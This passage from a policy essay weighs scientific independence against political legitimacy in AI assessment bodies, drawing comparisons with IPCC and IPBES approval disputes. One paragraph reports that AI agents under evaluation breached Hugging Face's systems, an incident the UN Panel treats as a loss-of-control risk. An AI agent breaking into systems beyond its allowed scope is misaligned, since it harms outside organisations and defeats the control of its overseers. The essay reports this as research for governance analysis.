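# Scientific Independence and Political Legitimacy in International AI Assessment Bodies

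## What is in conflict when scientists assess AI for governments?

International AI assessment bodies are groups of experts who review research on artificial intelligence (AI) and report the state of knowledge to governments. Two such bodies now exist: the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the UK government commissioned in 2023, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the UN General Assembly founded in 2025. Their scientific assessments are structured reviews of existing research that inform policy decisions but leave those decisions to governments. The findings must be free of political and commercial pressure for people to believe them, but governments accept findings more readily when they have taken part in the process.

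The appointment of the UN Panel in February 2026 showed that meeting one of these two needs does not guarantee meeting the other. Two of its 40 members are American: Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. Two is the most that any country may have under the Panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United States nevertheless voted against the appointments, one of only two countries to do so. Its delegate said that Washington would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, Newsday reported. Kumar and Palmer serve in a personal capacity, which means they take no instructions from a government or employer. They contribute American expertise, but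 their membership does not signify their government's consent. Their independence prevents Washington from telling them what to write, but it also allows Washington to treat the Panel as a project it has no part in.

Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Drawing on that experience, he argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers.

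### What an assessment body does

An assessment body reviews existing research, judges how strong the evidence is and reports where researchers agree or disagree. It does not do the work of regulators, standards bodies or testing institutes. Regulators can order a company to change or withdraw a product. Standards bodies write technical specifications, for instance on how to document a system, which companies adopt and laws refer to. Testing institutes, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine particular AI systems themselves.

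The UN has long kept assessment separate from rule-making. In 1955 the General Assembly created a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which evaluates sources, exposures and risks but sets no standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the committee's evaluations to shape safety rules. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits this separation with preserving trust in the committee through decades of geopolitical tension. The separation also means that the committee relies on other bodies to act on its findings. Like any assessment body, it has no power to compel governments that disbelieve or ignore it.

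The line between scientific assessment and accident investigation is less clear in practice. In September 2026 the UN Panel assessed a single event, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes a brief that places the incident in the context of wider research on AI agents. That comes close to an accident investigation, although the General Assembly did not give the Panel an investigator's power to demand documents.

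Four bodies matter most for the comparison:

- The Safety Report got its mandate from the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, chairs it, and over 100 experts contributed to the edition of February 2026. According to Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each nominated a representative to its Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair, while the authors kept full discretion over the content.
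- The UN Panel writes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, with shorter thematic briefs in between. Its members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report in July 2026 for the Global Dialogue, the annual UN meeting on AI governance.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dates from 1988. Its scientists take five to seven years over an assessment, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers, the short version for officials, line by line.
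- The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has done similar work on biodiversity since 2012. Governments help to set the scope of each assessment and approve its summary, usually in less detail than at the IPCC, and the authors draw on Indigenous and local knowledge as well as on journal articles.

### Why more legitimacy can mean less credibility

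Scientific independence is the authors' freedom to choose, weigh and report evidence without direction from governments, companies, donors or the host organisation. Credibility is how far users believe an assessment is scientifically sound. Political legitimacy is governments' acceptance that the process was fair, included them and considered their concerns. Uptake is the use of the findings in laws, policies, negotiations or official decisions.

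Independence is a fact about how authors work, whereas credibility and legitimacy are opinions that other people hold. Authors can be fully independent and still be disbelieved because outsiders can't check their independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made this complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They objected that the Panel had not shown how it handled disagreement, donors and its members' interests, and was in effect asking the public to trust it. They did not allege that anyone had captured the Panel.

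A framework from environmental research explains how these opinions lead to uptake or prevent it. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) compared four fields in which scientists supply information to decision makers: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international agricultural research, and North Atlantic fisheries. The best-known version of the argument, in the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), is that information influences action when users judge it credible, legitimate and salient. Information is salient, or relevant, when it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time.

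Each judgment has a threshold, and exceeding one threshold does not make up for missing another. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which addressed questions of little interest to its intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, and was largely ignored by them. The early IPCC focused on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, and participants from developing countries then raised doubts about the lack of scientists and perspectives from those countries.

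The thresholds cause trouble because a body often cannot raise all three judgments separately. Most users are unable to check the science, so they rely on outward signs: who took part, which organisation ran the process, and whether "interests" had a way in. The same sign can then raise one judgment and lower another. A ministry official's presence in the drafting room reassures that official's government that someone has heard its concerns, but suggests to everyone else that politics has shaped the text. Excluding the official reverses both effects. It may also make the assessment less salient, since officials know which decisions are coming up.

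Widening participation can lower legitimacy if some governments consider a new participant unacceptable. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because the list included a Russian expert who, in its view, had close ties to Russian state institutions.

An assessment can also gain credibility, salience and legitimacy together. When developing-country scientists join an assessment that northern scientists dominate, they may bring missing knowledge (credibility), better questions (salience) and a sense of ownership (legitimacy). In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions that a model of the local aquifer would be used to answer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal and university scientists built the model and kept their own peer review, so they controlled the answers.

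This evidence has limits for AI because the cases concern regional resources and users who mostly wanted the information, and nobody in them was guarding a strategic technology. Cash and colleagues concede they had found no formula for the balance. Nobody can measure a threshold in advance, so an analyst can explain almost any ignored report afterwards by saying it fell below one. The framework is therefore more useful for finding possible weaknesses in an assessment than for predicting whether people will use it.

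When governments appointed the UN Panel, the British delegate said that trust in its independence, rigour and ability to reflect diverse perspectives was essential both to its legitimacy and to the wide use of its reports, according to the UN record of the meeting. The EU's speaker also tied legitimacy to independence. Both therefore treated independence as a large part of what makes a process fair. China's delegate put more weight on whose needs the work would serve, asking the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue and reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

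### Independence from whom?

The word "independent" in a body's title doesn't specify whose influence its members are free of. The usual concern is government influence, and the usual safeguard is for members to serve in a personal capacity. But independence from governments doesn't guarantee independence from companies, or the reverse. A panel of industry researchers could defy every government and still avoid embarrassing their employers, and a panel of civil servants could be free of company influence but completely controlled by the state. According to Oweke, governments negotiating the UN Panel disagreed about how far to keep themselves out but widely agreed on keeping the large technology companies out. He doubts that they succeeded, since four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such firms in the United States.

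Donors can influence a body without employing anyone on it, because they choose what to pay for and whether to pay again. The UN Panel's preliminary report had support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Such an allegation can damage a body's credibility even if no donor ever asked for changes to a report, so disclosing the funding is not enough to resolve the conflict.

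Finally, the host organisation supplies staff, meeting rooms and a publishing channel, but it has its own interests. Oweke notes that UN agencies compete for mandates and money, so governments wanted the UN to give the Panel administrative help and stay out of its content. The International AI Safety Report has a different problem. Its authors control the text, but the UK government both commissioned the work and houses the staff who support it. The report stated on publication that its secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute.

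### Eight points of entry

An outsider can influence an assessment at eight decision stages: nomination, appointment, scope, drafting, review, approval, funding and secretariat. An invented case shows how they differ. Suppose a country called Arcadia uses an AI system to screen welfare claims, and several good studies find that the system wrongly rejects speakers of a minority language twice as often as other claimants. An international body is about to assess AI in public services, and Arcadia's government would prefer that the assessment leave out this finding.

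Arcadia's first opportunity is nomination, where it can propose engineers who build such systems and pass over the scholars who studied the errors. If only governments may nominate, those scholars cannot become candidates. An open call, such as the one that brought the UN Panel over 2,600 applications, lets them apply on their own.

When members are being appointed, Arcadia can lobby whoever draws up the list of candidates, or vote against the list if states have a vote. Candidates who know this may soften their public criticism of Arcadia while they wait, in which case its government benefits without having to act.

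Arcadia can also keep the finding out of the report without disputing it, by narrowing the assessment's scope. It can propose, in the name of focus, that the assessment cover only the most advanced general-purpose models, which would exclude a welfare-screening system however good the studies are. Real mandates set similar limits. The General Assembly confined the UN Panel to the non-military domain, which rules out an assessment of autonomous weapons.

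During drafting, the authors weigh the evidence and choose the words. Arcadia can send them an internal audit that shows no gap between language groups and withhold the data behind it. It can also pressure an author through a university it funds. These tactics would probably weaken a sentence rather than make it false, for example by changing "rejects twice as often" to "some studies report differences".

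During review, outsiders comment on a draft. Arcadia might submit two hundred comments, most of them obstructive, but one might correctly point out that the studies predate a repair to the software, which the authors need to know. Whether review corrects or distorts the report depends on whether the authors must only respond to comments or must also accept them. Readers can judge this only if the body publishes both the comments and the replies.

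Approval is the step that makes the text final. If governments approve it by consensus and line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, Arcadia's delegation can withhold its consent until the number or the country's name is removed. If the authors approve their own text, Arcadia can complain only after publication. The UN Panel works the second way, since its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

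Arcadia can use its funding to influence the next report, either by ending its contribution or by offering a larger one for work on the benefits of AI in agriculture. Staff it has lent to the secretariat could influence it less visibly, by leaving the studies out of the authors' reading list or delaying the translation into the minority language.

Political pressure is easier to see at some of these stages than at others. When governments fight over approving a report, there are witnesses and the disputed sentence visibly changes. A narrow scope or a one-sided list of nominees leaves no such trace, because the finding is never drafted. A body can therefore advertise that no government approved its report, even if the choice of scope or nominees ruled out a finding two years earlier.

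Excluding Arcadia from every stage would also have drawbacks. Its ministry runs the system, holds the records and may know about the software repair, and only Arcadia's government can fix the problem. If Arcadia had no part in the process, it would have an easy reason to reject the result.

### Why AI is a harder case than climate

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) judge that the impacts of AI are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more deeply entangled in national strategic interests. Climate assessment has political troubles too, and Oweke observes that approval at the IPCC has become increasingly difficult. But AI differs from climate change in three respects that bear directly on the conflict between independence and legitimacy.

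Speed is one of the things in conflict. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continued, the tasks would become more than a thousand times as long over a six-year IPCC cycle, even at the slower rate. They would become roughly three to six times as long in the ten months between the preliminary report and the annual report the Panel plans for May 2027.

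The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. This complicates the design of an assessment body, because the procedures that win governments over, such as joint scoping, rounds of review and negotiated approval, are slow. A body that adopts them gains legitimacy but risks losing salience, because its report may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

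AI assessors also have less direct access to evidence than climate scientists, who can measure the atmosphere themselves. Much of the best data on what the newest AI systems can do, and on how people use them, belongs to the companies that build them, and competition and legal risk influence what those companies share. Researchers often publish outside peer review because it takes too long. Assessors who insist on peer-reviewed work therefore miss evidence about the newest systems, while those who accept company data become dependent on the companies in a way that no rule about membership can remove. Tucker and colleagues found this weakness in the UN Panel's own report. The Panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and those close to them.

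Rivalry between the leading states also complicates assessment. By the Panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Most other states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, so they have the most to gain from a shared assessment. The governments with the most control over the technology need it least, and may see a finding about their companies as part of the rivalry. In the General Assembly, the American delegate said AI would determine "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

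China voted for the Panel, unlike the United States, but the rivalry between the two AI leaders still makes compromise harder. Making capacity-building the Panel's core issue, as Beijing asked, would please many developing countries but could confirm American suspicions about who steers the Panel. If the Panel left the subject out to reassure Washington, it would be less useful to the states that voted for it.

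## What happens when governments approve the text?

Neither AI body lets governments approve its findings, so the evidence on how approval affects a scientific text comes from climate and biodiversity science. The IPCC is the main case, because researchers have compared the drafts of its summaries with the approved versions.

### How an IPCC report is made

Three working groups write the IPCC's main reports. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions. A shorter synthesis report then draws on all three. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) take a working group's report through five steps:

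1. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected leadership, the Bureau, nominate people for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. The Panel, where the member governments sit, then decides whether to commission the report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's own Bureau selects them, looking for a spread of expertise, scientific views and regions, and it may add experts whom nobody nominated.
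3. The authors write a first draft from the published literature. Where scientists disagree and both sides have significant support, the authors must describe both views.
4. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft, and each government sends a single set of comments. Governments get a further round of written comments on the summary alone. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
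5. Delegates meet the authors, usually for about a week, and go through the summary line by line until they reach consensus.

Governments have less control over the chapters behind the summary. They "accept" the chapters as a whole without negotiating each line, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content.

The summary must also agree with the chapters, and the scientists who led the chapters attend the meeting to check that it does. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts a chapter. But they can't keep a finding in if a delegation withholds its consent until the finding is removed, because the shorter summary will still be consistent with the chapters. The rule therefore protects readers from false statements much better than from omissions.

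IPBES copied most of this procedure, including the formal standard of line-by-line approval, but it chooses authors differently. A panel of 25 experts, five from each UN region, selects the authors and must take at least four-fifths of them from government nominees. The IPCC has no such quota. Governments therefore have more control over who writes an IPBES assessment, but somewhat less over its wording, because IPBES approval sessions are less detailed.

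### Berlin, April 2014

The IPCC's Working Group III met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 to approve its summary for the fifth assessment. The summary condensed more than 2,000 pages into 33. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service with access to the closed meeting, counted more than 605 participants and representatives of 107 governments, just over half of the IPCC's 195 members (*Summary of the Twelfth Session of Working Group III*, 2014).

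One dispute was over how to group countries. Graphs in the draft showed greenhouse gas emissions by region or by income. The UN climate convention of 1992 instead sorts countries into fixed lists, and the industrialised countries on one list took on duties that the others did not. Sorting by income cuts across those lists, because it separates fast-growing economies such as China from the poorest countries and draws attention to how quickly emissions from the fast-growing economies have risen. Governments were negotiating the agreement they would adopt in Paris the following year, and some feared that a new grouping in an IPCC summary would be used to argue for new duties. They couldn't agree on a version, so the graphs and the accompanying text were cut at the meeting. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*,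 report that three figures and ten figure panels were lost.

The other dispute concerned the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had spent five years leading the underlying chapter with Zou Ji. Two weeks after the meeting, he published a letter of complaint he had sent to the working group's co-chairs. By his account in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014), the authors had revised the section for months in response to government comments and finished a new version on Monday 7 April. The full meeting reached it at about ten on Friday night. Delegates were unwilling to work through it there, so the co-chairs sent it to a contact group, a small closed meeting of delegates and authors, and gave the group two hours to find acceptable wording.

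The contact group deleted almost 75% of the text, by Stavins's estimate, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings. More than once, an objection from one or two countries was enough to remove a sentence. The full meeting approved the remainder at about three in the morning. Mach and colleagues measured a smaller cut of 66%, from 677 words to 233. The two estimates probably differ because Stavins started from the authors' version of 7 April, while Mach and colleagues started from the earlier draft that governments had reviewed.

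Stavins blamed the procedure rather than any particular country. The contact group included rich and poor states, and nearly all of them rejected text that didn't suit their position in the UN climate talks. Several delegates were negotiators in those talks, and the section assessed research on what such negotiations achieve. He called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest and said the process had "built political credibility by sacrificing scientific integrity". In a second article, *Understanding the IPCC*, in Resources, he added that governments had not questioned the scientific validity of the text they removed.

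His complaint covered only that one section. The approval process had not changed the 15 chapters or the Technical Summary, a longer digest that does not go through government approval, and he urged the IPCC to direct the public to those instead. The three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that he had raised important questions.

In July 2014 the journal *Science* ran three articles on the Berlin meeting by leading authors of the report. PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a notice from the Potsdam institute of co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer, presents them as a review of the deleted content and of the strengths and weaknesses of the process. They disagreed about what had gone wrong:

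- David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, in "Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries", treated the deletions as a real loss. Analysts need to group countries in order to explain where emissions come from, and the lists of 1992 no longer do that well.
- Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, in "Political Implications of Data Presentation", replied in effect that no grouping is neutral. A choice of categories suggests who is responsible for the problem, and delegates had reason to notice. They wanted scientists and governments to keep producing summaries together, and opposed insulating the text from politics.
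- Edenhofer and Jan Minx, in "Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values", compared scientists to mapmakers who chart several routes and leave governments to choose one. Facts and values are too entangled in climate policy for scientists to report the facts alone, so they should show which values lead to which route.

Dubash and his co-authors have a good point about the graphs. The tonnes emitted are data, but sorting countries by income is an analyst's choice, and another analyst might have sorted them by historical emissions. But the obvious remedy for a disputed grouping is to print two or three groupings side by side. The summary approved in Berlin included none, because when approval requires consensus, deletion is the only remedy a determined objector can always obtain. Their argument is also a weaker defence of the cuts to Stavins's section, where governments were judging an assessment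 of their own agreements.

### What changes between draft and final text

Berlin was unusual. Mach and colleagues compared the draft that governments received with the final text for all eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments, which the IPCC published between 2007 and 2014. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. The number of words deleted exceeded 30% of the number added only in the 2007 impacts summary and the Berlin summary, both of which had especially tense approval meetings.

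Politically sensitive passages usually grew too, as the counts by Mach and colleagues show:

| Passage in the fifth assessment | Words in draft | Words in final text |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature (Working Group I) | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent pause in warming (Working Group I) | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions (Working Group I) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts (Working Group II) | 113 | 259 |
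| Box on dangerous climate change (Working Group II) | 445 | 593 |
| International cooperation (Working Group III) | 677 | 233 |
| Box on dangerous climate change (synthesis report) | 156 | 0 |

The two boxes dealt with the same article of the climate convention, but one stayed in after long discussion while the other was dropped. Mach and colleagues therefore doubt that the subject alone decides the outcome, and think the mood of the meeting and the skill of its chairs also matter.

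They also classified all 886 changes to the Working Group II summary. The summary's authors made 598 of these before the meeting, mostly for clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The other 288 came during the meeting, and more of those added policy relevance or examples, or shifted the emphasis. Adjusting how heavily a statement was qualified made up only 6% of the purposes the researchers recorded for changes at the meeting.

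These results are only partly reassuring. Added qualifications can make a passage longer but weaker. The researchers also relied on their own knowledge of why each change was made to classify its purpose, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group whose summary they were studying. He defended the approval process as "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. His familiarity with the process makes the data richer, but an outsider might have classified some of the changes less favourably.

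Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC from outside, traces the summary of the 2014 synthesis report from drafting to approval in Copenhagen in "Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making" (2021). She treats the result as an agreement that authors and governments built together, rather than a finished scientific consensus that governments then either confirmed or damaged. The word counts are consistent with her account, since the summary grew by 35% overall even though the box on dangerous climate change was dropped.

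Later meetings have followed a similar pattern. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* used the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's notes on the 2023 synthesis report to argue that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the report's message. The notes at least let readers see which countries asked for which changes.

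Governments also change a good deal of text through written review, which gets less attention. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, traced the outcome of the 4,954 comments that governments sent on the draft summary of the 2022 mitigation report. They excluded comments from the EU and any that were editorial, made several points or concerned several passages, which left about 3,650. The report's authors took up 31% of these, and 8% led to a deletion.

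Many such changes improve the text. The United States asked why solar power had half the market share of onshore wind despite having about the same capacity. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity as solar panels of the same capacity.

Other changes may partly reflect nationality. Crippa and Bayer found that a government's comment was more likely to succeed when the academics responsible for the passage worked in that government's country. When such academics made up about a third of the authors, the estimated chance of success rose by some 20 percentage points. This favours countries that supply many authors. The comparison accounts for some governments writing better comments and some passages attracting more changes. Authors from outside research, such as ministry officials, had no clear effect, so Crippa and Bayer suspect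 career incentives, such as research funding and public appointments, more than government orders.

Their own experiment gives some reason to doubt the link with nationality. They asked IPCC authors whether they would accept invented comments and varied the government that had supposedly sent them. Academics were no more likely to accept comments from their own country. But the experiment was too small to detect modest effects, and participants decided alone, whereas in the actual process authors decide in teams and can appeal to the chapters. The link is therefore plausible but unproven.

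IPCC authors had acted on more than a thousand government comments on the 2022 summary before the approval meeting opened. This counts against a common description of the IPCC process, found in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, as scientifically independent except at the final stage.

### How much caution comes from scientists?

All these comparisons assume that the authors' draft presents the science without distortion. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues gave a reason to doubt this in "Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?" (2013). They reviewed studies comparing earlier projections with later observations, and found that IPCC assessments of the physical science had underestimated several important changes. Overestimates were less common.

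Brysse and her co-authors attribute this to professional norms. Scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, so an alarming claim that proves wrong harms them more than a mild one. The IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise, which ran from 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, illustrate this caution. Without any government having to ask, the IPCC's scientists left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because they found too little published research to quantify it.

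It is hard to say how much of the total caution comes from government approval. Authors know that governments will review their text, and some may soften a sentence in advance. Comparing drafts would miss this softening, and comparing projections with observations can't show why an author chose the lower number.

Anticipating government objections can also make a text stronger. In 2013 Working Group I wanted its summary to include the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change* describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, which was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The chapter authors had heard rumours of the opposition and had made sure beforehand that each sentence in the chapter had support. The passage stayed in the summary and nearly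 doubled in length.

Stavins's section had also gone through months of revision, but that did not protect it from the delegates. The carbon budget rests on a physical relationship that delegates could question but not easily refute. They could more easily object to a judgment about whether climate agreements work, and more of them had an interest in doing so.

If Brysse and her co-authors are right, excluding governments would remove only one source of caution, so an independent panel could still understate a risk.

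### Ownership against insulation

The argument for approval is that governments cannot later disown what they have accepted. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how approval turns member states into active participants and gives them ownership of the content. A delegate who agreed to a sentence in an IPCC meeting cannot easily call it false at a climate summit, and negotiators in the UN climate talks do usually treat the IPCC's summaries as the agreed account of the science.

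Governments have been less willing to stand behind text they approved when its findings had consequences. In October 2018 they approved the summary of an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Approving the summary had not obliged them to endorse the report or act on it. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw from both the IPCC and IPBES, whose summaries earlier administrations had helped to approve.

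Approval by a ministry's delegates also does not ensure that other politicians know what the summary contains. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that British MPs underestimate how soon global emissions need to peak, which is a central message of the approved summaries.

Approval can also fail completely. The seventh *Global Environment Outlook*, a UN assessment by 287 scientists from 82 countries, appeared in December 2025 without a summary for policymakers because governments could not agree on one. No previous edition had lacked a summary. According to a participant quoted in e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, the United States skipped the meeting until the very end, when it joined by teleconference and rejected most of the report. The scientists could still publish their chapters, but without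 the government endorsement that a summary would have carried.

In "When Does Power Listen to Truth?" (2004), the political scientist Peter Haas argued for insulating science from politics. In his view, science persuades governments when researchers reach agreement among themselves, by their own standards, and only then take it to officials. If governments helped shape the findings, opponents can dismiss them as politics. His model came partly from the Mediterranean, where a network of marine scientists and officials had helped bring rival states into a joint plan against pollution. He considered the IPCC a poor example of this approach because governments controlled it so closely.

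Haas's cases may have been easier, because cleaning up a sea costs far less than replacing the world's energy supply. Governments might have listened to Mediterranean scientists under almost any procedure. Insulating scientists from governments doesn't guarantee trust either. Two of the events that most damaged the IPCC's reputation were the leak of climate scientists' emails in 2009 and a false prediction about Himalayan glaciers in its 2007 report. Line-by-line approval caused neither, since the emails were the scientists' own and the prediction appeared in a chapter, which governments do not negotiate.

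The record supports a narrower version of each side's claim. Approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the agreed facts, and draws more attention to the summary than the chapters get. Approval works worst on questions about governments' own conduct, where Haas's warning applies most directly. The IPCC partly addresses this by publishing both the approved summary and the full chapters, which the deletions in Berlin left intact, but few ministers will read 2,000 pages to find what the 33-page summary omits.

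### The fight over the seventh assessment

The IPCC's current crisis began at the first step of its procedure, where governments agree on a report's schedule and budget by consensus. Since January 2024, they have failed at six sessions in a row to decide when the three working groups should publish the seventh assessment, although the authors are already drafting it.

The dispute turns on the second "global stocktake", a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement that should finish at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. The co-chairs of the working groups proposed to publish all three reports in time for it. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), a climate news site's account of the March session in Bangkok, a coalition of developed and developing countries supports that plan. China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want more time. By the October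 session in Addis Ababa, delegates had narrowed the choice to four options, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

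Only options 1 and 4 would deliver all three reports before the summit. Even then, the reports on impacts and mitigation would miss the stocktake's technical phase, which Bomzan says ends in June 2028.

Countries that favour a later date say that developing countries need time to review long drafts, and that science should not follow a political calendar. Their opponents reply that reports published after the stocktake will be less useful to it. Both arguments have merit, but the need for review time does not fully explain the split. Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that most countries, including the least developed ones and small island states, want the faster schedule. Those two groups have the fewest staff to review drafts. Saudi Arabia, China and Russia also played down the role of IPCC reports in the stocktake, which suggests that review time is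 not their only concern.

The deadlock over the timetable then spread to the budget. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia had warned that delaying the timetable could leave the budget unapproved. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in Addis Ababa governments agreed on neither the timetable nor the budget for the rest of the cycle, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the talks. Some countries objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour one timetable over another. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the IPCC's staff could not have spent even the money they had, so author meetings would have been at risk.

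Governments met again online in the first week of December 2026 and agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice". A second Carbon Brief *Q&A* (2026) reports that more than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part, and that a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to. The budget was therefore agreed without most African governments, although the procedure is meant to give every government a say.

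Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, accepted that the IPCC's work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions" (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Governments again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time to a session in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. The countries that wanted later publication may therefore get it without persuading the others.

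## Who controls the International AI Safety Report?

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, has the final say on what it covers, who writes it and how they word it. The governments that have delayed the IPCC's seventh assessment can advise him, but they could not delay the Safety Report. The UK has a larger role than other governments. It commissioned the report, published its rules and supplies most of its support staff.

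### From Bletchley to the second edition

The Bletchley mandate first produced an interim version by 75 experts, published on 17 May 2024, just before the next summit, in Seoul. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) acknowledged that the short time had left "many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly". He had kept companies out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest. For the next version, he invited them to submit evidence because they had driven most of the recent advances in AI and did research on its risks.

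The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The report had 96 contributors, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the draft.

A yearly report was too slow to keep up with important changes in AI, which could happen within months or even weeks, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, introduced shorter "key updates" between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. In November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, followed with an update on technical safeguards and risk management.

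The report's second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in Delhi. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restricted it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The 2026 edition was still the most recent full edition in June 2026, when the Australian government updated its web page on the report.

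In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the report's secretariat until countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". It expected talks at the UN and among national AI safety institutes to inform the choice. The report has since moved from the British government's website to its own site, but the secretariat had not moved a year after the promise. The February 2026 edition lists nine staff from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs.

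### Who decides at each stage

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of 33 short paragraphs. The UK government released it on the day it announced the Expert Advisory Panel, and said that it had drawn on good practice at bodies such as the IPCC. It did not copy the IPCC's approval procedure. Applied to the eight decision stages, the rules and later practice look like this:

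| Stage | Who decides | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Each invited government or organisation names one adviser | Choose anyone they like |
| Appointment | The chair picks the writers and senior advisers | The UK-run secretariat advises him on the choice of writers |
| Scope | The chair | Advise him |
| Drafting | The chair and writers | Nothing directly, though the secretariat coordinates edits |
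| Review | The chair and writers decide which comments to use | Comment on drafts through their advisers |
| Approval | The chair | Have their adviser's disagreement noted |
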